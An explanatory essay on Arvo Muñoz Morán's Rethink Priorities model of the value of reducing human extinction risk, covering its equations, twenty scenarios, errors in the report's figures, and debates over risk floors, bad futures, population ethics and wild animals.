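# Muñoz Morán's model of how bad human extinction would be

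## What does the report ask, and how does its model work?

*How bad would human extinction be?* is an October 2023 report from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good. Its author, Arvo Muñoz Morán, is a senior researcher there. The report uses a mathematical model to estimate the value of lowering the chance that humanity dies out, and contains little about how extinction might happen. A user enters guesses about how dangerous each future year will be and how good each year will be if people are still alive. The model then calculates the value of an action that makes some of those years less dangerous.

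The model assumes that a future with people in it has positive value. Rethink Priorities posted a version of the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. When a reader there asked about this assumption, Muñoz Morán answered that every scenario assumes positive value at all times and that the model could be extended to include futures of negative value. Because the model assumes that extinction would be a loss, it can be used to estimate the size of that loss but not to test whether there would be one.

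The report is the fifth post in Rethink Priorities' *The CURVE Sequence*, where CURVE stands for "Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation". The series is about expected value maximisation, the rule that one should weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total. Many people who accept the rule conclude that money should go to reducing the risk of human extinction, because the future could be so long and so populous that even a tiny reduction in that risk would do more good than any other use of the money. Some of the posts drop the rule or replace it, for instance with rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes. Muñoz Morán keeps the rule and asks whether that conclusion follows from it.

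Extinction risk is the chance that humanity ends in a given period. Existential risk also covers events that leave people alive but permanently destroy most of what humanity could have become. Earlier papers on this model use the term "existential risk", but Muñoz Morán recommends "extinction risk" because extinction is the only catastrophe in the papers' equations.

### The earlier model

The philosopher Toby Ord devised the first version of the model. Tom Adamczewski extended it in a paper that exists under two names, on the manuscript as Sittler (2018), *The expected value of the long-term future*, and in a bibliography as Adamczewski (2017). David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, turned it into an argument against the usual case for work on existential risk. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, the full technical version of the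 report, boils the shared model down to six assumptions:

1. Every century of human existence has the same value.
2. Every century carries the same risk of extinction.
3. Nothing of value happens after extinction.
4. An action removes a fraction of the existing risk, so that the same effort takes a 20% risk to 10% or a 2% risk to 1%.
5. The action lowers the risk in the present century only.
6. The century is the shortest unit of time.

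Call the value of a century v and the risk per century r. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − r, through the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future, E(w), where w stands for the world, is the value of each century times the chance of completing it:

E(w) = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Each term is the one before it multiplied by 1 − r. A series of that kind adds up to its first term divided by one minus the multiplier, which here gives

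E(w) = v(1 − r) / r.

With a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth four centuries like the present one. With a risk of 0.1% it is worth 999. (One equation in the technical report has v/r instead, which counts one period too many. The table of exact solutions further on has the right formula.)

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through the century rises from 1 − r to 1 − (1 − f)r, an increase of f·r. To see what that increase is worth, consider what survivors have. They have completed a century worth v, and they stand in front of a future exactly like the one people face today, worth v(1 − r)/r. The two together come to v/r. Multiply the extra chance of survival by what survival is worth, and the action has a value of

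f·r × v/r = f·v.

The gain from halving the risk does not depend on how large the risk is. When the risk is 20%, survival is worth five centuries and halving the risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, so the gain is half a century. When the risk is 2%, survival is worth fifty centuries but halving the risk adds only one percentage point, so the gain is again half a century.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, proves the result and draws two consequences from it. First, removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century, however long the future might be. An action that removes a trillionth of the risk is therefore worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more. Second, a higher risk does not strengthen the case for spending more to reduce it, although people who think the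 risk is high usually argue that it does. Ord, for example, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. A more dangerous century contains more risk to remove, but the model gives every later century the same danger, so there is less future to expect after it.

One could reject the fourth assumption and compare equal cuts in percentage points instead, but that weakens the pessimist's case further. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the published form of the argument, Thorstad (2023) shows that an absolute cut of size f is worth f·v/r, so cutting a tenth of a percentage point from a 0.2% risk is worth a hundred times as much as cutting it from a 20% risk. Ord worked in fractions because each percentage point ought to be harder to remove when only a few remain. Halving one century's risk might mean giving up new technologies or accepting far more surveillance.

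If value grows over time, reducing risk is worth more, but it is still worth far less when the risk is high than when it is low. If the second century from now is twice as good as the first, the third three times as good and so on, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century when r is 20% and fifty centuries when r is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the gap widens, and the figures are 4.5 and 49,950 centuries. Without growth, even a 10% cut in the risk of every century is worth only five-ninths of a century when r is 20%.

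Thorstad finds one answer for the pessimist, the Time of Perils hypothesis, on which the risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives this period. If a risk of 20% a century lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.01% a century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. The drop has to come soon, because if the high risk lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century.

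So the f·v result applies only to people who expect the present danger to continue indefinitely. It does not apply to someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% this century and 1% in each later century, because that person is pessimistic only about the present. Thorstad accepts this, so he spends most of the paper arguing that the Time of Perils hypothesis is poorly supported.

### The general equation

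Muñoz Morán drops four of the six assumptions. Value may change over time, and so may risk. An action may work for longer or shorter than a century. The unit of time is the year, because a model that moves in centuries has no room for a question such as whether transformative AI arrives in ten years or in forty. With the risk in year t written as r_t and the value of that year as v_t, the value of the future becomes

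E(w) = Σ (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2)…(1 − r_t) × v_t, summed over t = 1, 2, …, T,

where T is the last year of the universe, possibly infinite. The brackets multiply out to the chance that humanity is still there at the end of year t. Put constant values for r and v into this, let T run to infinity, and the earlier formula comes back.

An action M replaces the list of yearly risks with a lower one and so turns the world w into a world w′. Its value is the difference between the two futures:

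E(M) = E(w′) − E(w).

The same subtraction gives a negative value of mitigation for an action that makes matters worse, such as one that increases political instability and makes nuclear war more likely. The report sets such cases aside.

Muñoz Morán keeps two of the old assumptions. The model still treats reductions in risk as fractional, because diminishing returns seem realistic. It also still assumes that nothing of value follows extinction, because dropping that assumption would require a different approach altogether. The drawback is that the model gives no value to animals that outlive humanity or to any civilisation that might arise after ours.

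The model also uses a single number for the value of a year. Adamczewski, writing as Sittler, had split that value into the number of beings alive and the average value of their lives, and had noted that the average could be negative. Muñoz Morán measures value in units of v_c, the value of one year of the world in 2023. The report describes this as about 8 billion people at 0.85 quality-adjusted life years each, or about 6.8 billion quality-adjusted life years in total. A quality-adjusted life year is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one.

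### Value paths, risk patterns and persistence

The report combines five value paths with four risk patterns to make twenty scenarios. A value path describes how good each year is if humanity survives to see it. This value can stay constant, or it can grow linearly, with the square of time or with its cube. The cubic path represents a civilisation that spreads into space in all directions, filling a sphere whose volume grows roughly with the cube of time. The growth paths come from models that count in centuries, where the second century on the cubic path is eight times as good as the first and the third is 27 times as good. It would be absurd to assume the same growth over three years. Muñoz Morán therefore stretches each growth path so that it reaches the same values at the same dates, with year t worth (0.01t + 0.99) to the power of one, two or three.

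The fifth path is logistic, so it grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a cap. In the code notebook that accompanies the report, Muñoz Morán (2023) sets the growth rate at 3% a year and the cap at one million present-year units, roughly what the cubic path reaches after 10,000 years.

| Value path | Year 1 | Year 101 | Year 501 | Year 1,001 | Year 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
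| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 101 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 4 | 36 | 121 | 10,201 |
| Cubic | 1 | 8 | 216 | 1,331 | 1,030,301 |
| Logistic | 1 | 20 | about 766,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |

The logistic path completes almost all of its growth within 600 years, while the cubic path takes 10,000 years to catch up and then keeps growing. The risk pattern determines how long humanity is likely to last, and therefore which path yields more value.

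The first risk pattern is a constant 0.2229% risk of extinction a year, which compounds to 20% per century, the figure Thorstad uses to represent pessimism. The second, the Time of Perils, has the same yearly risk for 100 years and 0.01% a year from then on. This lower risk is the model's long-run risk floor, the yearly risk that never goes away, and it compounds to about 1% a century.

The third pattern generalises the Time of Perils into the Great Filters Hypothesis, in which humanity faces one or more periods of unusually high risk, with low risk in between. The Time of Perils is the case with a single filter. The name comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote in 1998 about filters a civilisation must pass to last. The report suggests that if AI is the first filter, later ones might include leaving a dying sun or meeting hostile aliens. The default version has two filters of 100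 years each, 500 years apart. In the fourth pattern, exponential decay, the annual risk starts at 0.2229% and shrinks steadily towards one in a billion, as it might if humanity kept getting better at surviving.

Multiplying out the default numbers gives the chance that humanity is still around at two later dates.

| Risk pattern | Yearly risk | Alive after 1,000 years | Alive after 10,000 years |
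|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.2229% throughout | 11% | about 1 in 5 billion |
| Time of Perils | 0.2229% for 100 years, then 0.01% | 73% | 30% |
| Two Great Filters | 0.2229% for 100 years, 0.01% for 500, 0.2229% for 100, then 0.01% | 59% | 24% |
| Exponential decay | 0.2229% at first, halving about every 6,900 years | 12% | about 1 in 1.3 million |

The report introduces exponential decay as the optimistic case, but with these settings the risk decays so slowly that it is nearly as deadly as constant risk for the first thousand years. Readers who expect the danger to fade over a few generations can use the Time of Perils row instead, or change the decay rate in the notebook.

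The action has two properties. Its efficacy, f, is the fraction of the existing risk that it removes while it lasts. Its persistence, P, is how many years it lasts. A law that restricts computing power for AI might last five years, until a new government repeals it. A shield in space against asteroids might last thousands. The report uses persistences of 1, 5, 50, 500 and 2,000 years. In each case the action takes effect immediately and at full strength, then ends abruptly. If the yearly risks are 50%, 50%, 20% and 40%, an action with an efficacy of one half and a persistence of three years changes them to 25%, 25%, 10% and 40%.

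The model reproduces the old result on the new scale when persistence is one year and value and risk are constant, as it should. In the notebook, Muñoz Morán removes 99.999% of a single year's risk, and the gain is 0.99999 of a present year.

### A worked example

The technical report contains one fully worked case. Value is constant at one unit a year, and the universe ends after 10,000 years. The risk is 0.2229% a year for the first 100 years and 0.01% a year after that. The author picks the 0.01% figure "for no particular reason". The action halves the risk for five years.

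The report's figures imply a one in five chance of extinction in the first century, but its text mistakenly calls this a one in five chance of survival. A footnote gives the correct figure, which is that a yearly risk of 0.2229% leaves an 80% chance of surviving 100 years. A 20% chance of survival would require a yearly risk of about 1.6%, seven times as high.

Without the action, the value of the future is 5,116.5 present years. About 89.5 of these come from the first century and the other 5,027 from the following 9,900 years, each weighted by the probability that humanity reaches it. With the action, the total is 5,145.2. The value of mitigation is the difference, 28.6 present years, or about 195 billion quality-adjusted life years at the report's conversion rate.

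Five slightly safer years yield almost 29 years of value because humanity must survive years 1 to 5 to reach any later year. The chance of survival in an ordinary perilous year is 99.7771%, and the action raises it to 99.88855%. Dividing the second figure by the first and compounding over five years gives 1.0056, so the action raises the chance of reaching each of the 9,995 later years by a factor of 1.0056, or about 0.56%. For example, the chance of surviving the first century goes from 80% to about 80.45%. Since nearly all of the future's value lies after year 5, the total value of 5,116.5 years also rises by nearly 0.56%, which is about 28.6 years.

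About 28.1 of those 28.6 years fall after the first century, so the gain depends heavily on the low risk that is assumed to follow the perils. In a notebook run where the risk stays at 0.2229% for good, the same action is worth 2.5 present years. The cut-off at year 10,000 also matters, because the figure has not settled by then. Muñoz Morán writes in a footnote that it settles for a large enough T and that one may think of this universe as infinite. When Muñoz Morán runs the Time of Perils world for 40,000 years, halving the risk for five years is worth 44.4 present years.

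## What do the twenty scenarios show, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

For the main results, Muñoz Morán sets efficacy at 0.0001, meaning that an action removes 0.01% of the existing risk. A yearly risk of 0.2229%, for example, falls by about 1 in 4.5 million in absolute terms. Muñoz Morán calls this efficacy "one basis point", although that term normally means an absolute change of 0.01 percentage points, which would be much larger. The table gives the value, in present years, of such an action when it lasts for five years.

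| Risk pattern | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00050 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of Perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two Great Filters | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Exponential decay | 0.00052 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The smallest figure, 0.0005 present years, is about 3.4 million quality-adjusted life years. The largest is roughly 110 million times as big. Muñoz Morán compares this to the length of a pencil versus the distance from London to Sydney.

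All of this spread comes from what the future is worth. The four risk patterns start at the same yearly risk, so over its five years the action does practically the same thing in all twenty scenarios. For an action this weak, a simple approximation reproduces the table:

E(M) ≈ f × (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_P) × E(w).

Five years at 0.2229% a year add up to a risk of about 1.1%, and the action removes one ten-thousandth of that. If most of the future's value lies after the action ends, the action is therefore worth about 1.1 millionths of the future, whatever the future is worth. The future is worth 448 present years with constant risk and constant value, and about 49 billion under the Time of Perils with cubic value.

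Growth in value and a fall in risk each raise the result much more when combined with the other. At constant risk, switching from constant to cubic value multiplies the result by about 680. At constant value, switching from constant risk to the Time of Perils multiplies it by 18. Making both changes multiplies it by 110 million, compared with about 12,000 if the two effects were independent. Under constant risk, humanity lasts about 450 years on average, and by then a year on the cubic path is worth only about 165 present years. Under the Time of Perils, if humanity survives the first century, it can expect to last another 10,000 years, and a year that far ahead is worth over a million present years.

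The same reasoning explains why the logistic path gives a result more than 500 times as large as the cubic path's under constant risk, but a smaller one under the Time of Perils. Logistic growth comes early enough that humanity benefits from some of it even if it doesn't survive long.

### Persistence and the second filter

Under the Time of Perils with cubic value, an action that lasts one year is worth 10,900 present years, and one that lasts fifty years is worth 546,000, or fifty times as much. Extending it to 500 years only raises the value to 1.29 million, because the action removes a fraction of each year's risk and little risk remains after the perilous century. The yearly risks add up to 11.1% over the first fifty years and 26.3% over the first 500, of which 22.3 points fall in the perilous century and only 4 in the 400 years after it.

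Constant risk has no such break. With constant value as well, extending an action from 50 to 500 years multiplies the result by about six, and even an action that lasts forever is worth only 0.045 present years. Muñoz Morán concludes from this case that an extra year is "much more valuable" for a one-year action than for a hundred-year one. The difference in the formula is smaller. The later year is worth about 80% of the earlier one, because humanity has an 80% chance of surviving until then. Muñoz Morán's conclusion fits the Time of Perils better, because a year just after the perilous century carries about one twenty-second of the risk of a year within it.

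Muñoz Morán doubts that the effects of many real actions last longer than fifty years, because politics and technology change and actions that cut risk a lot for a long time are rare. Someone else might also have taken the same action later. If an action protects the world for ten years but another group would have taken it in year five, the first group cannot take credit for all ten years.

A reader of the Rethink Priorities post suggested two exceptions, benign AI and self-sustaining settlements on other planets. Each new settlement would make it harder for a single event to kill everyone. Muñoz Morán agreed that either could lower risk for a long time, but said that any one project is unlikely to bring them much closer. This matters when choosing the model's inputs, because a grant can aim at a lasting achievement without having a lasting effect itself.

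A second filter lowers the value of an action with short-lived effects by 18 or 19%, because humanity must survive another dangerous century. Its chance of doing so is 80%, compared with 99% for the same century in the Time of Perils scenario. If the action's effect persists for 2,000 years, however, the second filter raises its value by about 23%, because the action also reduces the risk from the second danger.

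In the notebook, Muñoz Morán interprets this as a kind of pessimism that works against Thorstad's result. Believing that more dangers are coming can raise the value of action if the same action helps with several of them, whereas believing that each danger is severe lowers it. Better institutional decision-making or an aligned AI might help with several dangers in this way. But when the notebook extends the comparison to 100,000 years, sufficiently persistent actions are again worth more in the single-filter world.

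### Where the text and the table disagree

Several sentences in the report do not match its results. The table matches the notebook's saved output, so it is more reliable than those sentences.

The largest error is Muñoz Morán's statement that, for persistence up to fifty years, the value of mitigation runs from one ten-thousandth of a present year to two billion present years. At an efficacy of 0.0001, the maximum is about 546,000. The "two billion" may come from the notebook's separate run in which the action halves the risk, where fifty years of persistence give 2.8 billion. Or it may be a slip for two million, the Time of Perils figure for 2,000 years of persistence.

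The report also states that, under the Time of Perils, cubic value makes mitigation 11 million times as valuable as constant value does, but the table gives about 6 million. The reported 25% loss from a second filter should be 18 or 19%. The single-filter value is about 24% higher than the two-filter value, so Muñoz Morán may have divided by the two-filter value instead of the single-filter value. The report puts the gain from greater persistence at up to 30 times in the constant case, but the table shows a factor of 300 between one year and 500.

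The constant-value figures vary more than the paper reports. The smallest is 0.0001, about 200 times lower than the median of about 0.02 across all risk patterns and persistences, yet according to the text every constant-value figure lies within one order of magnitude of the median.

### Finite totals and small credences

Muñoz Morán proves that the values in all twenty scenarios are finite, even if the universe lasts for ever. This avoids a problem with some arguments about the far future, which produce infinite values that make comparison impossible.

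The proof uses the ratio test from elementary calculus. Divide next year's contribution to the value of the future by this year's, and the result is

(1 − r_{t+1}) × v_{t+1} / v_t.

If this ratio tends to a limit below 1, the contributions eventually shrink at least as fast as a geometric series, and their sum is finite. On every value path in the report, growth slows until each year is worth almost exactly as much as the one before, so the second factor tends to 1. The first factor tends to 1 minus the long-run risk floor, so the ratio ends up below 1 as long as the floor is above zero. The value of mitigation is the difference between two such sums, so it is also finite.

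The yearly contributions can take a very long time to start shrinking. On the cubic path with a risk floor of 0.01%, they rise for about 30,000 years because value grows faster than the chance of survival falls. The proof fails if risk falls to zero or if value grows exponentially without a cap. With growth of 3% a year and a risk of 0.01%, each contribution is almost 3% larger than the last, so the sum grows without limit. Muñoz Morán acknowledges both exceptions.

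The summary of the Rethink Priorities post is wrong in practice to conclude that a "minuscule credence" (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) in one scenario cannot overshadow the collective view. A 1% credence in the Time of Perils with cubic value adds 546 present years to the expected value of the five-year action, about a million times the action's value in the constant case. The credence would have to fall to about 1 in 110 million before the two contributions were equal. The conclusion would be right if it meant only that no scenario outweighs the others at every credence, however small, as one with infinite value would.

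If each of the twenty scenarios gets an equal credence of 5%, the action is worth about 5,750 present years, but 86% of that still comes from two scenarios, the cubic ones under the Time of Perils and under two Great Filters.

### The dispute over the long-run risk floor

The floor of 0.01% a year drew the most substantial criticism under the post. One reader pointed out that it gives humanity a chance of roughly 10^−43 of lasting a million years after the perils. A civilisation that had already lasted two million years would have the same chance of reaching three million. In the reader's view, this practically assumes that no advanced civilisation can last long, and it is why the model never had to run past 140,000 years.

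Muñoz Morán replied that the defaults have little data behind them and that nobody should anchor on them. At the start of a century, the same floor gives a 99% chance of surviving it, which does not sound very pessimistic. Muñoz Morán reported no strong intuition about whether risk will rise or fall over the coming centuries, but agreed that a Time of Perils followed by decaying risk would be a good addition.

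How much the floor matters depends on the value path. For constant risk and cubic value, leaving aside the stretching from centuries to years, the exact solution in the technical report is

E(w) = (1 − r)(1 + 4(1 − r) + (1 − r)²) / r⁴,

which is close to 6/r⁴ when r is small. The fourth power has a simple origin. Humanity lasts about 1/r years, and on a cubic path a typical year in that span is worth something proportional to (1/r)³. Stretching the path changes the 6 but leaves the fourth power in place. With constant value the future grows only in proportion to 1/r.

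Another reader cited a guess by the researcher Carl Shulman that long-run risk might be one in a million per century. The argument is that a rich civilisation spread across many star systems, with strong defences against disease and war, might have few ways left to go extinct. This risk is 10,000 times lower than the report's floor, so under cubic value it multiplies the value of the future by 10^16. Under the Time of Perils, the value of the five-year action rises from 54,600 present years to about 5 × 10^20.

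The low figure can matter even to someone who thinks it is probably wrong. If someone gives 90% credence to the report's floor and 10% to Shulman's, the expected future under the Time of Perils rises from about 8,000 present years to about 8 million, even with constant value. If the floor could be anywhere down to zero, the average may be infinite even though each individual floor gives a finite answer.

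Learning from survival has a similar effect. One reader described a model in which the risk per century is constant but unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 initially equally likely. The chance of extinction in the first century is then one half. If humanity survives, high values of the risk become less likely, and the chance of extinction falls to one third in the second century and, after another survival, to one quarter in the third. The chance of surviving n centuries is 1/(n + 1). These chances shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so the expected value of the future is infinite even if every century has the same value. Muñoz Morán responds to worries of this kind by suggesting that physics may set a limit, through the heat death of the universe or the finite amount of matter within reach.

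The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines the uncertainty more systematically. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. The paper compares $1 million spent on public health, which buys about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, with the same sum spent on existential risk. The value of the second option is

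p × ∫ (v_e + v_s × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt.

Here p is the increase in the probability that a civilisation exists 1,000 years from now, v_e is the yearly value of life on Earth, v_s is the yearly value per settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. The rate r covers any event that wipes out the difference the money made, such as extinction or the rise of another civilisation that would have filled the gap.

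Tarsney's estimate of p, 2 × 10^−14, is deliberately low. It assumes that all of humanity's work over 1,000 years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that work. But r matters most and is the hardest parameter to estimate. When Tarsney allows for uncertainty about r and the other inputs, the case for longtermism becomes stronger, but it may then depend on small probabilities of enormous payoffs.

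The paper also shows why the factor of 10^16 is too large. Stars are much denser inside the Milky Way than outside it, so Tarsney's civilisation moves to a slower growth curve once it has filled the galaxy. Filling the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 1.3 million years, but with Shulman's floor, the pure cubic path continues for 100 million years.

Thorstad has replied to such optimism in work on the "moral mathematics" of existential risk. Long survival requires low risk in every period, so a claim about the far future that looks modest can imply a demanding one about each century. At constant risk, humanity has even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years only if the risk per century is below about two in a million. Thorstad also questions how fast settlers would spread. In Tarsney's model, the money does more good on existential risk if the rate is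 below about 1.3% a century. If settlers take 1,000 years to fill each planet before moving on, the threshold drops to about 0.15%. Muñoz Morán's floor of 1% a century lies between the two.

Thorstad is right that such safety would be remarkable, but it need not depend on separate luck in each century. If a civilisation could reach a stable, well-defended state, that would lower the risk in all later centuries. The expected value then depends on one's credence that a civilisation will reach such a state, and even a small credence is enough for this possibility to account for most of the expected value. Thorstad's argument gives a reason for a low credence, but it does not show that it should be as low as one in many millions.

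### The exponential-decay row

In the exponential-decay scenario, risk falls toward a floor of one in a billion per year, but the table hardly reflects this because the code that produced it stops the decay row at 10,000 years. One footnote in the technical report gives a general horizon of 120,000 years, and another mentions 100,000 years for this risk pattern.

By then humanity has about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of being alive, but the remaining years can still matter because the risk keeps falling. In a longer run, Muñoz Morán finds that the chance of survival levels off at about 2 × 10^−10, or one in five billion. If humanity survives that long, it faces almost no danger and can expect roughly another billion years. Adding those years to the five-year action gives very different results on three of the paths.

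| Value path | Figure in the table | Estimate with the later years included |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00052 | 0.00052 |
| Linear | 0.0031 | about 2.3 |
| Quadratic | 0.033 | about 46 million |
| Cubic | 0.56 | about 1.4 × 10^15 |
| Logistic | 203 | about 203 |

The cubic estimate multiplies the survival chance of 2 × 10^−10 by the value of a billion-year future, about 6 × 10^30 present years, and then by the 1.1 millionths that the action adds. The result makes one of the table's smaller entries by far its largest and widens the overall spread from eight orders of magnitude to eighteen.

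Muñoz Morán warns about this in the notebook. When the scenario runs for millions of years, the value of the future seems to settle, then shoots up, and would settle again only much later, so the choice of end date "really matters". Muñoz Morán attributes the surge partly to the computer reaching the smallest number it can represent. Some runs do reach that limit, at around 10^−321, but a survival chance of 2 × 10^−10 is far above it. With the default settings, the surge follows from the model's assumptions.

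The corrected cubic figure is no more believable as a forecast, since it assumes cubic growth continues for billions of years, long after a civilisation would have filled the galaxy. The linear, quadratic and cubic entries in the decay row are best left unused. The Time of Perils row does not have this fault. Its higher floor makes the sums converge early, so the horizons in the code capture at least 98% of each total.

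## What changes if the future is bad, or includes animals and digital minds?

The Rethink Priorities post leaves negative value paths and non-human sentience to later work. The equation already allows negative value paths, because v_t can be any number. The calculations here that use negative values extend the model and are not Muñoz Morán's findings.

In the worked example of halving the risk for five years, about 0.49 of the 28.6 present years gained fall in the first century and 28.14 after it. Leave the first century as it is and let every later year be worth x present years. Then

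E(M) ≈ 0.49 + 28.14x.

If x is −0.1, the action is worth about −2.3 present years. It breaks even when x is about −0.017, which means the later years are only about one fifty-seventh as bad as 2023 was good. Without the cut-off at year 10,000, the break-even point is about −0.011. If the risk stays at 0.2229% permanently, the break-even point is about −0.24, because humanity is unlikely to see many of the later years.

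The same calculation works with probabilities. Suppose the later years will either all be as good as 2023 or all be as bad as 2023 was good. The action then has positive expected value only if the chance of the good future is above 49.1%.

The far future matters even more on the growth paths. Under the Time of Perils, removing 0.01% of the risk for five years gains 54,600 present years if value follows the cubic path. If the future were a mirror image of that path, with negative value growing at the same rate, the same action would lose about as much. A one-in-six-million credence in that bad future would cancel the 0.0089 present years that the action gains under constant value. But a good cubic future counts just as heavily in the action's favor, so whether the action is good or bad in expectation depends on which of these very large futures is more likely.

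### Would a long future be good?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that reducing extinction risk would probably do more good than harm. They think the answer depends mainly on futures in which humanity settles space, because those would include far more beings than futures in which it stays on Earth.

They begin by projecting today's world, with its people, farmed animals and wild animals, onto many planets. The total welfare is positive if they weight each being's welfare by its number of neurons, but negative if they use the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth of a human's neurons counts for a ten-thousandth of a human under the first rule and a hundredth under the second. With the higher weight, the suffering they assume among wild animals outweighs the happiness of the people.

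Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is about what powerful future agents will want. Those agents' values could be parallel to the values people today would hold after long reflection (they want the same things), orthogonal (they care about things that leave us indifferent) or anti-parallel (they want exactly what we would deplore). Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future values to lie somewhere between parallel and orthogonal, because there are far more ways to differ from us than to be our exact opposite. Some agents would use their resources to create happy beings, and far fewer would set out to create miserable ones.

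The weak point in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument is harm that nobody intends. Factory farming exists because people like meat, not because they want chickens to suffer. Agents with orthogonal values might treat sentient workers or simulated minds the same way. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that even a little concern for such beings could make a large difference, but they leave open how the intended good would compare with the unintended harm, which their argument needs to answer. They also cite the writer Brian Tomasik, who points out that humane values have little control over the world now and doubts that they will have much more later.

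Our descendants could stop settling space if things were going badly, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option is worth little. Agents good enough to give up settling space for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly well, while indifferent or malicious agents would carry on. In their rough model, the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90% confidence, and the option to stop adds 0.07.

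They conclude that space settlement has positive expected value on most views that judge outcomes by welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority. That supports leaning towards a good future, but the twenty scenarios assume that a good future is certain.

### Ethics and attitudes to risk

People who agreed on what the future would contain could still disagree about whether it was good. The model adds up quality-adjusted life years, which fits total utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains. Mogensen (2023) examines the alternatives in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*.

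Many people think that creating a miserable person makes the world worse but that creating a happy person makes it neither better nor worse. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. It seems to favour extinction, because any long future will include some miserable people and the happy ones would count for nothing. Mogensen shows that the inference fails, with an example about two people:

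- In the first outcome Afryea lives alone, with a welfare of 5.
- In the second, Afryea has 5 and Beom-seok also exists, with 1. Beom-seok's life is worth living, so adding it is neutral and this outcome is no worse than the first.
- In the third, both have 4. This is better than the second outcome, because the total is higher and the shares are equal.

The third outcome is therefore no worse than the first, even though Afryea has lost a unit of welfare and the only other change is a neutral addition. This means that a neutral addition can offset something bad. By similar reasoning, it can also offset something good, so the asymmetry gives no easy argument for survival either.

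Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's lifetime welfare before adding up the results. If the critical level is 10, a mildly good life with a welfare of 8 counts as −2, and a future full of such lives has negative value. Someone who gives equal credence to this view and total utilitarianism, which subtracts nothing, should act roughly as if the critical level were 5. Mogensen knows of no plausible view of this type with a negative critical level, so uncertainty between these theories makes survival look worse than it does under total utilitarianism. Credence in average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, might offset some of this effect.

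Attitudes to risk also affect whether extinction is worse than survival. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines that humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a long, happy future and a 1 in 10 million chance of an equally long, miserable one. By expected value, the happy future counts a hundred times as much. Pettigrew instead uses a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak that lets a cautious person give extra weight to the worst outcomes. In one version, the weight of the happy future shrinks to 1 in 10 billion and that of the miserable one doubles to 1 in 5 million, so extinction is the better prospect under this rule.

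Mogensen replies that extinction is a gamble too, since other animals or a hostile AI might live on. The rest of the universe may also contain a great deal of happiness or suffering, so Mogensen includes a 20% chance of vast happiness and a 20% chance of vast suffering, each far larger than anything at stake on Earth. Events on Earth then make little difference to how bad the worst case is, and even much more cautious versions of the rule favor survival again.

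### When animals outlive humanity

If other animals survive and their welfare matters, the model's value of zero after extinction is wrong, but in a simple case it is easy to replace. Let S_t be the chance that humanity is still alive in year t, and let a_t be the value of that year if humanity is gone. Over any finite number of years,

E(w) = Σ [S_t × v_t + (1 − S_t) × a_t] = Σ a_t + Σ S_t × (v_t − a_t).

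The first sum is the same with and without the action, so it cancels out of the value of mitigation. The model then works as before, but with v_t replaced by v_t − a_t, the difference in value between a year with humans and a year without them.

This simple version requires a_t to be the same however humanity dies out, but in reality it depends on the cause. Mogensen notes that an engineered pandemic would probably spare animals distantly related to humans, because pathogens rarely cross large genetic distances. Toby Ord attributes about a fifth of this century's existential risk to such pandemics. Other catastrophes might kill every animal on Earth.

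Invented numbers can illustrate how much this can matter. Suppose human lives contribute 1 to the value of a year. Wild animals contribute −5 in a world without people but −3 in a world with them, because cities and farms have replaced much of their habitat. A year with humans is then worth −2. If a pandemic killed only humans, each later year would be worth −5, so preventing it would increase value by 3 for every year that humanity survives. If a catastrophe killed everything, each later year would be worth 0, so preventing it would reduce value by 2 a year.

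The argument that wild animals have bad lives is based on how they reproduce: many species have huge numbers of offspring, most of which die young and often painfully. Wild vertebrates outnumber people by about 10,000 to one, and insects and spiders by at least 100 million to one, so their total welfare could matter a lot even if each animal is given little weight. Mogensen considers the argument far from conclusive, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that too little is known about these animals' experience to judge. If their lives are good on average, the fall in animal numbers counts against humanity rather than for it. Populations of land vertebrate species have shrunk by an average of 28% in forty years.

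People might eventually improve wild animals' lives, as they already do on a small scale with vaccines. They might also spread suffering by using insects and other animals to make new planets habitable. Without humanity, suffering on Earth would end in one to two billion years, when the brightening sun boils away the seas. Only a technological civilisation could keep the biosphere going for longer, and that would be good only if the lives in it were good.

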